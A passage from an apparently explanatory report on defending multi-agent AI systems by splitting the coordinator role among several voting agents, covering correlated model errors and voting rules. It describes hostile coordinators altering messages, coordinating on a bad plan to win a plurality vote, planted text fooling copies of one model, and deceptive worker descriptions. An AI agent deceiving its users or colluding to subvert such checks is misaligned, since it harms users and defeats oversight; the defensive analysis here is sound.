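independent ones. With $\gamma = 0.25$, four coordinators count as 2.3, and even a thousand count as fewer than four. *Odds Law* also proves that voting is not always useless when errors are related. If shared circumstances never make a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, a large enough majority still converges on the truth. A planted text that fools most copies of a model is a circumstance that does.

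Using different models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models on one leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both models were wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

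These figures concern errors of knowledge, not planted instructions. The closest evidence on planted text comes from PlanFlip, in which critics often approved altered plans written by another copy of their own model.

A company can measure this dependence and choose its voting rule to suit. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted losses on new cases and selected the number of votes to require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. A company could use such a model to decide how many coordinators must approve an email containing private data. Its estimates would be less reliable against an attacker who looks for text that fools every coordinator.

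Coordinators can also share an owner. The travel website could run four different models and tell them all to favour the same hotels, so dividing the role protects the traveller only if parties with different interests run the coordinators.

### The duties that division protects

Of the coordinator's tasks, combining results benefits most from being divided among several agents. The workers can send the same signed replies to every coordinator, and the coordinators then have a narrow job that often has a right answer. If the database agent reports "Engineering" and one of four coordinators writes "Sales", the other three can outvote it. DecentLLMs and SAC do essentially this job. In their tests, every agent received the whole question and none had to split a task.

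Dividing the coordinator's role can also help keep instructions to other agents and reports to the user truthful, if no coordinator delivers the group's decision alone. A coordinator that did could change the message, so an email agent, for example, should act only on an instruction that enough coordinators have signed, and the user should receive the answer from several of them.

Dividing the coordinator's role does less to make the choice of workers fair. The coordinators can vote on a short list of workers, but they all read the same descriptions, so one deceptive description might mislead them all.

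Under limited delegation, a dishonest coordinator cannot hand out permissions alone if the other coordinators have to approve them. But they need to see the relevant data to judge the request, so Mark's social security number could pass through four coordinators' contexts instead of one.

Even a simple vote needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Exact matching treats "Engineering" and "the Engineering department" as different. Comparing meanings avoids this but can miss a changed digit in an account number. The safest approach is to have coordinators fill in fixed fields that code can compare, such as the recipient, amount and date. This works for payments but much less well for summaries or plans.

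Planning benefits least from being divided among several agents. Suppose seven coordinators, five honest and two hostile, each write a plan. The honest ones may write five different faithful plans, while the hostile ones submit the same bad plan. The bad plan then has the most votes, with two. If the company requires a majority instead, no plan wins.

The coordinators could instead vote on whether the user's request calls for each proposed step. This makes planning more like a choice between attacking and retreating, and it should work well against an added step such as an email to an outsider. It works less well when something is missing. If no coordinator remembers that the traveller asked for a quiet hotel, nobody will propose that condition for a vote. Steps approved separately can also make a poor plan together. For example, the group might approve booking a non-refundable flight from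 one plan and checking the conference dates after the booking from another.

Agents can also negotiate a plan without an orchestrator. According to *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, systems that plan jointly resist hostile agents because no agent controls how the task is split, but the long discussions take a lot of time and tokens. Letting each agent plan only its own part uses less of both but gives up this protection, because every agent that handles the task can misdirect the rest of it. In tests of systems that pass a task from agent to agent, one hostile agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail and raise token use by as much as 7.7 times.
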